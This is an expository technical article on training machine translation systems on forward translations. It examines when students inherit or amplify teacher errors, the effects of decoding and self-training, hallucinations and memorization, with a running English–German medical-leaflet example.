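# Training translation systems on forward translations: inherited errors, translationese and human preference

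## Forward translation and the case against adapting to it

Machine translation systems learn from sentences paired with their translations. Forward translation produces such pairs without human translators. A system translates real text from the source language, and developers then train a system on the result as if a person had translated it. They can use this method to train a small, fast system on the translations of a large, slow one. They can also use it to adapt a general system to one kind of text, such as medical leaflets, when no human translations are available. The objection is that machine translations contain mistakes and tend to read like translations, so a system that learns from them may pick up both faults and even make them worse.

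### How a system learns from sentence pairs

A neural translation system is a network that assigns probabilities to words. It takes a source sentence $x$ and whatever part of the translation already exists, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (In practice the units are tokens, which are often pieces of words.) The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole translation $y$:

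$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training computes the loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a pair and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. *KD4MT* (de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 papers on translation systems that learn from other systems, explains that the network receives the correct previous words at each step of training, not its own guesses. Large language models learn to translate in much the same way, with the source sentence in the prompt and the translation as its continuation.

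This loss does not measure whether $y$ is a good translation of $x$. If $y$ contains a wrong word, the loss falls as the network gives that word more probability.

Human-translated sentence pairs are scarce, but text in a single language is plentiful. A well-known English–German experiment from 2015 had 4.2 million pairs and 160 million German sentences without English translations. Machine translation can turn such text into pairs in two ways. Forward translation starts with source-language text and generates the target side, while back-translation starts with target-language text and generates the source side, using a system that translates in the reverse direction.

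Suppose a developer wants an English–German system for the leaflets that come with injectable drugs. An English leaflet reads "Discard the pen 28 days after first use." The pen is an injection device, which German leaflets call a *Pen*. A general system trained mostly on news translates the sentence as *Entsorgen Sie den Stift 28 Tage nach dem ersten Gebrauch*, but a *Stift* is something to write with. Forward translation adds this pair to the training data. The student, the system being trained, is given a genuine English sentence and trained to produce *Stift*. Each pair like this makes the student more likely to use *Stift* when it translates leaflets.

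With back-translation, the developer starts from a sentence in a German leaflet, *Entsorgen Sie den Pen 28 Tage nach der ersten Anwendung*. A German–English system translates it as "Dispose of the pen 28 days after the first application." That is a mistake too, since *Anwendung* means "use" here, but now the wrong word is in the input. The answer is the German author's own sentence, with *Pen* in it. The student learns to turn slightly odd English into good German, which does little harm when real leaflets arrive with normal English. Back-translation has other dangers. If the German–English system had dropped "28 days", the student would have learned to supply a number that its input lacks. Still, Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, see the greater problem in forward translation, because its errors "directly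 affect the gold labels", the answers on which the student trains.

Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, put the contrast in two formulas. Let $m$ be a real sentence, $\hat t$ the model's translation of it, and $\hat s$ its translation in the reverse direction. A model that trains on its own forward translations minimizes

$$-\log p_\theta(\hat t \mid m),$$

and a model that trains on back-translations minimizes

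$$-\log p_\theta(m \mid \hat s).$$

Forward translation puts the synthetic sentence on the target side, while back-translation puts it on the source side. Both were tested on a language model with three billion parameters that could barely write Odia, a language of eastern India. After three rounds of training on its own translations into Odia, 99% of the model's outputs contained no Odia script, and most were in English. Its score on ChrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation mainly in short character sequences, fell from 7.18 to 0.54. Back-translation raised the score to 19.39 with no human-made pairs and to 41.32 with a thousand. The figure without pairs is the fairer comparison, because the model trained on its own output had none either. This model was about as weak a teacher as anyone would try, so its collapse is an extreme case.

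### Who the teacher is, and what the training is for

Forward translation always involves a teacher, the system that produces the translations, and a student, the system that trains on them. In self-training, the teacher is an earlier state of the student. In sequence-level distillation, a student, usually a smaller one, trains on whole-sentence translations from a separate teacher. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Isa, 2020) uses "forward translation", "self-training" and "self-learning" interchangeably. In almost half of the papers that de Gibert and colleagues surveyed, the teacher and student have the same number of parameters, so the word "distillation" does not guarantee a stronger teacher.

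The difference matters for the leaflet because a stronger teacher may have learned that the device is a *Pen* and can pass that on to the student. A system that trains on its own output has no such source. Zhang and Zong (2016), in *Exploiting Source-side Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, concede that this method cannot produce new word translations. They expect that training on many more arrangements of source words will instead make the network better at processing them.

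Developers can use either kind of teacher for domain adaptation. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Saunders, 2021, revised 2022) defines it as any scheme to improve an existing system's translations for a certain topic or genre without training a new system from scratch. Developers usually train the system further on text from that domain. Forward translation suits this well because source-language leaflets are easy to collect, self-training needs no second model, and a developer can even translate a customer's document and train on the result.

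### Measures of translation quality

Human judges commonly rate a translation's fluency, which is how natural it reads, and its adequacy, which is how fully it keeps the meaning of the source. The sentence with *Stift* is fluent but inadequate. Bogoychev and Sennrich had native speakers rate fluency and adequacy from 1 to 5. The judges saw only the translations when rating fluency, but also saw a human reference translation when rating adequacy.

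BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its word sequences overlap with those of a human reference. It takes little compute, and most of the papers in de Gibert and colleagues' survey report it. But the score can drop as much for a harmless synonym as for an error like *Stift*.

COMET is a family of learned metrics that predict human quality ratings, some of them without a reference translation. Their scores generally match human judgments better than BLEU scores do, but they also miss some errors. XCOMET-XXL, for example, does not check which language the output is in. The failed Odia system of Bathla and colleagues scored between 29.60 and 42.27 on it with mostly English output, while the untrained model had scored about 20. Bathla and colleagues discarded the scores as invalid.

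Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average $-\log p$ per token, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the token. Researchers often read a low value as a sign of natural text, but dull, predictable text also scores low.

### From phrase tables to language models

The idea is older than neural translation. In *Transductive learning for statistical machine translation*, Ueffing, Haffari and Sarkar (2007) credit a 2006 paper by Ueffing with first proposing self-training for statistical translation. Statistical systems of that time used phrase tables, which are lists of phrase pairs with probabilities. They had such a system translate the test text itself, scored the translations, and built an extra phrase table from the better ones. On a Chinese–English test set from 2006, BLEU rose from 27.9 to 28.1 when they kept every translation,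 and to 29.3 when they kept only those above a confidence threshold.

They admitted that it is not obvious why a system should learn anything from its own output, and gave two reasons why it can. First, selection discards bad translations, which gives the good phrases more weight. Second, the new phrase table concentrates probability on phrases that matter for the text being translated, which is a form of domain adaptation. The second reason applies even without selection, and most of the gain on a 2004 test set came without it. The score rose from 31.8 to 33.1 without selection, and to 33.5 with the best selection method.

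Back-translation became prominent with neural systems. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) trained English–German systems on 4.2 million sentence pairs. Adding 3.6 to 4.2 million back-translated sentences raised BLEU by 2.8 to 3.7 points across the two directions. They also adapted a news system to TED talks by training it further on back-translated talks, which raised BLEU from 25.5 to 26.7 on one test set. Using human translations of the same talks raised it to 28.4. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) described training with hundreds of millions of back-translated sentences.

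In 2016, Zhang and Zong trained translation systems on forward translations of source-language text. They were already worried about the synthetic targets, and suggested freezing the decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation, when training on synthetic pairs. In their Chinese–English experiments, they ranked 6.5 million Chinese sentences by how many of the words also occurred in their human-made pairs. Adding forward translations of the top half raised BLEU on the 2006 test set to 32.35, from 29.27 without any forward translations, but adding all of them lowered it to 28.06.

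In the same year Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, gave distillation its standard form for translation:

1. Train a teacher on human-made pairs.
2. Let it translate the source side of the same training set again, with beam search, a procedure that keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step.
3. Train the student on the result.

Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in BLEU. It also beat a student of the same size trained without distillation, by 4.2 points with the simplest way of generating text and by 1.7 with beam search. This counts against the crudest form of the objection, because the machine's translations helped a small student even though human translations existed for every sentence. Machine translations are more regular than human ones, so they are easier to fit.

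Abdulmumin and colleagues report another awkward case, in which a system trained partly on forward translations was clearly better than the system that produced them. Their original English–German system, trained on about 153,000 human-made pairs, scored 10.25 BLEU. They used it to translate 400,000 English sentences, then trained a new system on the old and new pairs together, without filtering the translations or freezing any parameters. The new system scored 20.98. The low baseline left a lot of room for improvement, though, and BLEU doesn't show which of the old mistakes remained.

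Translation models of 2025 and 2026 are routinely trained on machine-written targets, mostly from a stronger teacher and after heavy selection. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes a family of open models trained partly on translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team had Gemini write 128 translations of each chosen source text and used a learned metric to pick the best. This gave up to 10,000 examples per language pair, and the team added human translations for additional languages with few resources. A second phase of training rewarded good translations by several measures, one of which penalized phrases that a native speaker would not write. Professional translators then marked errors in ten language pairs. The largest model beat the Gemma 3 model it was built on in seven pairs, matched it in the two pairs into German, and did worse from Japanese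 into English, where it mistranslated names. The team did not trace that fault to the synthetic data. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) describes a set of about 3 million pairs that included translations by the language model DeepSeek-V3 and was filtered partly with DeepSeek-V3's own scores. Self-training is also still used. In *CycleDistill* (2025), a language model translates 20,000 sentences from Indian languages into English, trains on the result, and repeats this for three cycles.

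The practice now reaches beyond translation systems. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline in which Gemma 4 translates whole documents as training text for general language models, then scores its own translations from 0 to 100. Those scoring at least 75 are kept, though the developers note that the model may favor its own output. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) announced a machine-translated corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens in 36 languages, reported encouraging first results, and called for study of the pitfalls of "non-natural" data. Meta's system for 1,600 languages, which Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe in *Omnilingual MT*, was instead built with back-translation, pairs mined from existing text, and new human translations. For most of those languages, no teacher model writes well enough to supply target translations.

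### The argument against adapting to forward translations

In a survey, Saunders warns that when a model is adapted to a domain using forward translations, "any forward translation errors will also be reinforced by adaptation". The model may also learn to write translationese, the systematic ways in which translated text differs from text first written in that language. Saunders notes one clear advantage of forward translation, which is that the source sentences stay natural, so the student does not adapt to artificial input.

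"Reinforced" can mean two things. In error inheritance, a student makes an error because its teacher's translations contained it. In error amplification, the student makes the error more often than its teacher does, or more often than a similar model trained on the original data. A student that writes *Stift* exactly as often as its teacher has inherited the error without amplifying it, so evidence of inheritance is not enough to show amplification.

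Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. *Students fit the target text they are given.* This follows from the loss, which rewards whatever stands on the target side.
2. *Machine-written targets contain systematic errors and translationese.* "Systematic" matters here. If the teacher writes *Stift* in one leaflet and *Pen* in nine, the student mostly sees the right answer. If it writes *Stift* every time, the student has nothing to set against it.
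3. *Training does not remove these faults.* This premise is the easiest to attack. Ueffing and colleagues discarded doubtful translations before training, Google's team picked one candidate in 128, and the students of Kim and Rush and Abdulmumin and colleagues improved on machine-written targets. Those gains are averages, though, and an average can rise while a particular error stays.
4. *People notice the result.* Saunders relies on Bogoychev and Sennrich, whose judges found a system with back-translated data more fluent than one with forward-translated data. Both systems learned from a mixture of human and synthetic news text, with no separate step of adaptation, so the finding carries over to adapted systems only by inference.

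If all four hold, a developer who adapts a system to forward translations of medical leaflets gets one that repeats the teacher's medical mistakes in unnatural prose, and readers will mind. Saunders notes that the outcome depends heavily on the quality of the teacher, the system that produced the translations.

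## Which errors a student copies and which it averages away

How faithfully a student copies a given mistake from its teacher depends on whether the teacher makes the same mistake every time and on how the developer picks one translation from the many the teacher could write. A count of errors does not measure either factor.

### The loss on a teacher's translations

Suppose a teacher translates a sentence $x$ many times, or translates many sentences so alike that the student treats them as one. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of the resulting pairs that have $y$ as their target. The student's average loss on them is

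$$L(\theta) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Kim and Rush wrote the loss for sequence-level distillation as a sum of this kind over all possible translations. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y q \log q$ splits it into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of } q} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

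The entropy measures how varied the teacher's translations are. It does not contain $\theta$, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree on every translation, and positive otherwise. Minimizing the loss therefore brings the student's distribution as close to $q$ as the student's size and training data allow. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025) starts from the same identity.

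A student that reaches the minimum gives each wrong translation a probability equal to its share in the training pairs. But $q$ is the distribution of translations in the training set, which can differ a good deal from the teacher's own probabilities.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Suppose a teacher translates "pen", the injection device, correctly as *Pen* in 40% of leaflet sentences. The other 60% could be split evenly among six wrong translations, such as *Stift*, *Feder* and *Kugelschreiber*, or it could all be *Stift*. The error rate is the same, and a student fits both distributions equally well. But translation systems normally output the most probable wording, so a student trained on the scattered errors writes *Pen* every time, while one trained on the repeated error writes *Stift* every time. The first student still gives the wrong translations some probability, but each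 has only 10%, compared with 40% for *Pen*.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) makes this distinction precise for models that answer questions about charts. Let $P(a^*)$ be the probability of the correct answer and $\beta$ that of the most common wrong one. The most likely answer is correct exactly when $P(a^*) > \beta$. If the most common wrong answer has at most $1/L$ of the total probability of wrong answers, then any answer with a probability above $1/L$ must be correct. In the scattered version of the pen example, $L$ is 6, and *Pen*, at 40%, is far above one sixth. In the systematic version, $L$ is 1, so no amount of agreement can show that an answer is correct. When the chart models' majority answer was wrong, the median $L$ was only 1.33 to 1.50, so these errors were mostly systematic.

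A teacher that always picks its most likely wording translates the same sentence the same way each time, so its errors are not random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make the general point that a teacher's errors in machine-made labels are a fixed function of the input, which theories of random label noise do not describe. Errors are "scattered" only relative to the patterns that a student can learn. If a teacher writes *Stift* whenever the sentence mentions a first use and *Pen* otherwise, a small student may learn only a random mixture of the two, while a larger one can learn the rule.

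### Decoding as a threshold

Now give the teacher a probability of 0.6 for *Stift* and 0.4 for *Pen*. Decoding is the step that turns such probabilities into text, and the developer can do it in two ways. Sampling draws words at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so about 60% of the pairs contain *Stift*. If $s$ is the student's probability for *Stift*, its average loss on the word is

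$$-0.6\log s - 0.4\log(1-s).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6/s = 0.4/(1-s)$, so $s = 0.6$. If we instead always take the most likely translation, every pair contains *Stift*, and the loss, $-\log s$, keeps falling as $s$ approaches 1. If the teacher's probability for *Stift* is 0.4, a student trained on samples learns to use it with probability 0.4, while taking the most likely translation removes the error from the data.

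| Teacher's probability of *Stift* | How the developer makes the pairs | What the student learns | What the student writes when it takes its likeliest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | sampling | 0.6 | always *Stift* |
| 0.6 | likeliest translation | nearly 1 | always *Stift* |
| 0.4 | sampling | 0.4 | always *Pen* |
| 0.4 | likeliest translation | nearly 0 | always *Pen* |

Choosing the likeliest translation therefore amplifies errors whose probability is above a threshold and removes those below it. With two candidates, the threshold is one half. With more, it can be lower. For example, *Stift* is the likeliest translation at 0.35 if *Pen* has 0.3 and other wordings share the rest.

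The student amplifies the error if we compare it with the teacher's probabilities, since the probability of the error grows from 0.6 to nearly 1. But a teacher that always picks its most likely wording already writes *Stift* in every leaflet, so a student that does the same has only inherited the error. A student at 0.6 is still easier to correct than one near 1, because a modest number of good translations would shift its preference to *Pen*. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) similarly argues that all-or-nothing labels hide the teacher's uncertainty from the student, which makes errors accumulate faster.

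Cha and Cho get settings between the two methods by raising each probability to a power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 becomes 0.69. With a power of 5 it becomes 0.88, and it approaches 1 as the power grows. They test this on data that form eight clusters of points, with a small student that can represent only one. Trained directly on the data, the student settles in the middle, where there are almost no points. Trained on a teacher sharpened with a power of 100, it covers three of the clusters well and misses the rest. This helps to explain the success of Kim and Rush's small students, but sharpening depends on frequency alone, so it removes correct but less common wordings along with rare mistakes.

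The threshold is less clear for whole sentences. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) still describes the standard method as training on the teacher's most likely translation, approximated with beam search. But a sentence has many possible translations, and even the most likely one has a low probability. In Kim and Rush's English–German experiments, the translation produced by the simplest decoding method had an average probability of 1.3% under the teacher. Suppose translations with *Stift* have a total probability of 60%, spread over sixty wordings at 1% each, and translations with *Pen* have 40%, spread over twenty wordings at 2% each. The most likely single sentence would then contain *Pen*, even though *Stift* is more likely overall.

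Still, the sharpening is easy to measure. Kim and Rush's distilled student put 16.9% of its probability on its own highest-scoring translation, against 0.9% for a student of the same size trained on human translations. The distilled student was worse at predicting the human test translations, with a perplexity of 22.7 against 8.2, but better at settling on one good translation, as measured by BLEU.

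Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, isolated the effect of decoding by running the same trained systems with both sampling and beam search. Some translations in the training data mostly repeat words from the source sentence, which is a known fault. Sampling produced such translations at almost exactly the same rate as the training data, while beam search produced them more often. Beam search also favored the more common gender of pronoun in the training text, which was male in English and *sie* in German, which can mean "she", "they" or "you". In another comparison, sampling recovered 35% of the cases of "she" and beam search recovered 4%. This comparison isolates decoding less well, because they had stopped training the beam-search system early to equalize the BLEU scores.

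*To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (Luo, Cherry and Foster, 2024) measured how often translations keep the grammatical pattern of the source, and its results only partly fit the threshold. Beam search raised that share most for patterns that were kept about half the time, where a threshold would also have the largest effect. But it also raised the share for many patterns that human translators seldom keep, and a pure threshold would have lowered it. Luo and colleagues suspect that the design of the systems itself favors source-like structures.

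### A system that improves on its own translations

In self-training the teacher and the student start out as the same network, and the formulas lead to an odd prediction. He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, spelled it out. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the system that made the translations, and let training continue from there. If the translations are fair samples from the system, the direction in which training pushes the parameters is

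$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*} = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*} = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first step holds because the derivative of $\log p_\theta$ is the derivative of $p_\theta$ divided by $p_\theta$, which cancels the factor in front. The second holds because probabilities sum to 1. The student already matches its teacher, so the KL divergence is zero and there is nothing to learn. The system should therefore neither correct nor amplify its errors.

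He and colleagues tested this with 100,000 English–German sentence pairs, drawn at random from a set of 3.9 million. The base system trained on these pairs scored 15.6 BLEU. It then translated the English sides of the remaining 3.8 million pairs, trained further on its own unfiltered output, and trained once more on the 100,000 real pairs, after which it scored 17.5.

Insufficient training of the base system does not explain the gain. It had already begun to overfit, and other learning rates did no better. Where the prediction went wrong becomes clear from variants of the experiment, each with a single round:

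| How the system chose its translations | Dropout while training on them | Noise in the source sentences | BLEU after synthetic pairs | BLEU after real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beam search | yes | no | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| sampling | yes | no | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| beam search | no | no | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| sampling | no | no | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| beam search | no | yes | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| beam search | yes | yes | 16.6 | 19.3 |

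The fourth row comes closest to the assumptions of the equation, and there the equation is right. Training on the synthetic pairs left the system at 15.5, practically where it began. (The later rise to 16.0 presumably comes from the second pass over the real pairs, so perhaps 0.4 points of every final score owe nothing to self-training.)

Beam search breaks the assumption that the teacher's translations are fair samples. Its translations are better on average than sampled ones, so the student learns to produce directly what the teacher found only by searching. This is the sharpening described above. Replacing beam search with sampling lowered the score by half a point.

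Dropout mattered more, since removing it lowered the score by 1.2 points. This common training technique switches off a random part of the network's internal values at each step. The system translates with dropout off and trains with it on, so an impaired version of the network has to reproduce the intact network's translations.

The last two rows extend the idea to the input. He and colleagues randomly deleted, masked and shuffled words in the English sentences but kept the translations of the original sentences as targets. When they also used dropout, the score rose to 19.3. Paraphrasing the English had about the same effect as scrambling it, and after three rounds of training the gain exceeded six points.

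### Smoothing, and the return to real pairs

He et al. suggest that noise helps a system learn from its own flawed output by making the system smoother, so that it treats similar inputs alike. They tested this on the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99, a task small enough to examine every possible input. A small network learned from 250 examples, labeled 4,000 further sums itself, and trained on those answers. They measured smoothness by the spread of the network's answers among neighboring sums. This spread fell from 9.1 to 8.2 with plain self-training, and to 7.3 when they added noise by swapping the two numbers at random. After a final round of training on the 250 real examples, the average error had fallen from 7.6 to 6.2 with plain self-training and to 4.5 with noise.

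Their maps of the errors show that smoothing can help or hurt. A bad answer surrounded by good ones tended to improve, but elsewhere bad answers spread to neighbors that had been better. In the leaflets, one stray *Stift* among sentences with *Pen* is likely to disappear, and so is one stray *Pen* among sentences with *Stift*. The distinction between scattered and systematic errors still applies, but the majority that matters is now the one among similar sentences.

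Smoothing alone therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, and He and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the final training on real pairs. In the best variant, training on the synthetic pairs raised BLEU from 15.6 to 16.6, and training on the real pairs then raised it to 19.3. With three rounds and paraphrased input, training on the real pairs last gave 21.8, while mixing them with the synthetic ones gave 18.8. Keeping only the translations that the system was most confident about raised the mixed result to 20.0 but didn't improve the result with real pairs last (21.6).

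Machine-written targets worked better than human translations in one experiment. He et al. scrambled the English side of the 100,000 real pairs and trained the system on them before the usual final step. With the human translations as targets, the system ended at 11.3, well below where it had started. With its own translations of the same sentences, it ended at 16.0. They argue that the machine's targets are simpler and that a network can still fit them when the input is damaged.

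BLEU also rose on a larger data set, from 28.3 to 29.3 with all 3.9 million pairs and 20 million more English sentences. For English into Nepali, it rose from the base system's score of only 4.8 to 6.5, the same as with back-translation.

These experiments refute the claim that training on forward translations always reinforces errors, and the older rule of thumb that self-training works only if many of the predictions are right, because a system at 4.8 BLEU gets very little right. The Odia model of Bathla and colleagues, which collapsed when trained on its own output, was even weaker and had no human-made pairs to return to.

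But a narrower case against adapting to forward translations remains. He and colleagues did not count particular mistakes, as later work on hallucinations and memorized text has done, and their results give no reason to expect that a system which always writes *Stift* would stop doing so. A developer who adapts a system to leaflets also usually works in the opposite order, training first on real pairs from general text and then on synthetic ones, with no human translations of leaflets to correct the resulting errors. The figures for that order are the ones from before the final step, when the gain was at most one point, and even then the new sentences came from the same collection as the real pairs.

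### When correct neighbors outweigh a mistake

Theorists have since worked out when smoothing corrects more errors than it introduces, mostly for classification, where each input has one right label. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) relies on expansion, which means that any small group of examples within a class has a neighborhood several times its size. Suppose a teacher mislabels 10% of a class, and correctly labeled neighbors of these examples make up another 20%. A student that must treat neighbors alike contradicts its training labels on the 20% if it gives both groups the wrong label, but only on the 10% if it gives both the right one. The right label therefore has the lower training loss, although nothing in the data marks which labels are right.

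The argument holds only if similar training examples are translated correctly, and with a systematic error none of them are. If every leaflet in the training data has *Stift*, a student that writes *Stift* everywhere matches all of them.

Whether a student copies an error depends on the student as well as the data. Lang and colleagues show that a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making further ones. In their example, two crude rules label a set of reviews: a text with "incredible" is positive, and a text with "horrible" is negative. A student that only weighs individual words can put all its weight on those two and reproduce the rules, mistakes included. A student that uses a pretrained network's representation of the whole text does better than the rules it learned from. Their reasoning suggests that students will readily copy terminology errors,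 because a wrong translation tied to a single word is about the easiest kind of mistake to fit, and fitting it causes no errors elsewhere.

Other results identify conditions under which self-training helps. According to *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024), a classifier can improve by training on its own predictions when the original labels are noisy. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) proves that self-training can bring simple classifiers close to the best possible accuracy if the first labeler's error is below a fixed constant. A gap between the classes may also be necessary. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) describes a case without a gap in which retraining leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, much like the fourth row of He and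 colleagues' experiment. These results don't transfer directly to translation, where one sentence has many acceptable outputs.

### Recent work on training with majority answers

Research on language models now studies the same question under the name "sharpening". Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the observation that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. It can only move probability toward outputs the model already rates highly, and the paper counts beam search as one rough way to find them. Self-training helps if the highly rated outputs are also good and the model gives good outputs enough probability from the start. The teacher with *Stift* at 0.6 does not meet the first condition.

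A common version trains a model on the answer it gives most often, which is close to always taking the likeliest translation. Khanbayov and Kurban had a seven-billion-parameter model answer questions about eight differently drawn versions of each chart, then trained it on its own majority answers. On chart types kept out of training, accuracy fell by 10 to 27 points in all five runs, while the model's answers agreed with each other more often. Where the majority answer had been wrong from the start, as it often was with scatter plots, the model tended to give the wrong answer more consistently after training. This is amplification in the strict sense, since the student did worse than the teacher it started from. However, the study covers only one model on artificial charts, and the size of the drop varied a lot.

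*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in models that reason through problems step by step. A popular wrong answer earns the reward and becomes more frequent, which makes it even more likely to win the next vote. The majority answer is wrong sharply more often on harder questions. Forward translation usually avoids the fastest form of this loop, because developers translate the whole text once before they train on it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training was considerably more stable with labels from a fixed earlier version of the model than with labels that changed as the model learned, and performance was about the same.

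Training that relies on a model's own consensus can also improve its majority answers. With the method proposed in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), majority answers became correct more often on all four hard benchmarks, by 2.4 to 3.3 points. The paper points out that sharpening alone should never turn a wrong majority into a right one, so something else contributed, perhaps an effect related to the smoothing that He and colleagues found, where what a model learns on one problem carries over to others.

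In translation, *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) reports consistent gains from having several models produce the synthetic translations together, compared with one model working alone. We would expect this when the models make different mistakes, because combining their outputs can remove errors that only a few of them make. But if all the models learned from news text and write *Stift*, combining them won't correct that error.

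## Hallucinations, memorised text and word choices passed on by teachers

Researchers have tested whether students inherit their teachers' errors by counting errors such as hallucinations, memorized text, mistranslated rare words and wrong genders. The findings often depend on which model the student is compared with, because a student can make an error less often than its teacher but more often than a similar model trained on human translations.

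### Planted errors and the data a teacher produces

A hallucination is a translation that is detached from its source or repeats itself in a loop. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives an example of the first kind, in which a German sentence about strict inspections became a fluent English passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

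They suspected that mismatched pairs in the training data cause hallucinations, so they added some to test this. They added 21,000 pairs in which the target was unrelated to the source to 160,000 German–English pairs, making up about 12% of the total. They trained four systems, each with a different pattern of mismatch, and a fifth without the added pairs.

Two of the patterns had clear effects. In one, 21 German sentences each appeared 1,000 times, with a different wrong translation every time, and the system then looped on 16 of the 21. In the other, 21 wrong translations each appeared 1,000 times, with a different German sentence every time. For 8 of 21 sentences it had never seen, that system produced an exact copy of a translation from its training data. The damage hardly showed in BLEU on an ordinary test set, where the two systems scored 34.0 and 33.3, against 33.7 without planted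 pairs.

All five systems then served as teachers and translated the German side of the original 160,000 pairs. To find suspected hallucinations, Raunak and colleagues took the 1% of translations least similar in meaning to their sources and counted those that the teacher had also given for a different sentence or that repeated a phrase too often.

| Planted pairs in the teacher's training data | Suspected hallucinations |
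|---|---|
| (original human translations, no teacher) | 41 |
| none | 120 |
| 21,000 different sentences, each with a different wrong translation | 119 |
| 21 sentences, each with a new wrong translation every time | 124 |
| 21 wrong pairs, repeated unchanged | 136 |
| 21 wrong translations, each with a new sentence every time | 688 |

Even the clean teacher's data contained more flagged translations than the human data did, an amplification relative to the original corpus. Part of that increase may be harmless, because a machine tends to translate paraphrases identically, and this method mostly detects identical translations of different source sentences.

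The jump to 688 is harder to attribute to anything else, since the teachers differed only in the planted pairs. It also fits the distinction between scattered and systematic errors: adding 21,000 wrong translations that never recur did not change the count, while adding 21 that recur a thousand times each raised it almost sixfold. The teacher had carried the fault over to sentences outside the planted set.

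But Raunak and colleagues did not train a student on any of this data. They expected the hallucinations to affect a student but left testing this to later work, so their counts describe only the training data, not what a student would learn from it. The problem also occurs in back-translation. When they used the same kinds of systems for that, the pattern with 21 recurring wrong translations produced 7,280 suspected hallucinations in a million sentences.

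### Students that memorize text they never saw

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students for five language pairs, with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each. They used sequence-level distillation to train each student on the translations of a larger teacher. They also trained a baseline model of the same size as the student on the human translations. The student and the baseline differ only in their target text, so differences between them should come from the teacher's translations.

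Distillation improved average scores, with the students 0.7 to 2.3 BLEU above the baselines. Dankers and Raunak then looked for two rarer faults, memorized text and hallucinations, which earlier work had linked. In that work, Raunak and colleagues tried 30 common words, one at a time, in front of each of the 100 training sentences that their system had memorized most. At least one word caused a hallucination for 51 of these sentences, compared with one of 100 other sentences.

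In the 2025 study, a model has "extractively" memorized a training example if it writes the complete target after seeing at most three quarters of the source. For instance, a student given only the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago team" wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", though it hadn't seen the part of the Polish phrase that mentioned football. In the table, memorization is a percentage of the training examples that the model reproduces exactly, and loops are a rate per 100,000 translations.

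| Language pair | Memorized: teacher | Student | Baseline | Loops: teacher | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 12 | 21 | 14 |
| German–English | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 20 | 32 | 23 |
| Polish–English | 3.74 | 1.43 | 0.84 | 21 | 44 | 48 |
| English–Polish | 4.74 | 3.35 | 2.39 | 16 | 37 | 33 |
| French–German | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 18 | 73 | 45 |

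Students memorized 57% more than the baselines on average, and more in every language pair, but always less than their teachers. They inherited this memorization, because the human translations could reach them only through the teacher. Memorization was amplified relative to the baselines but not relative to the teachers.

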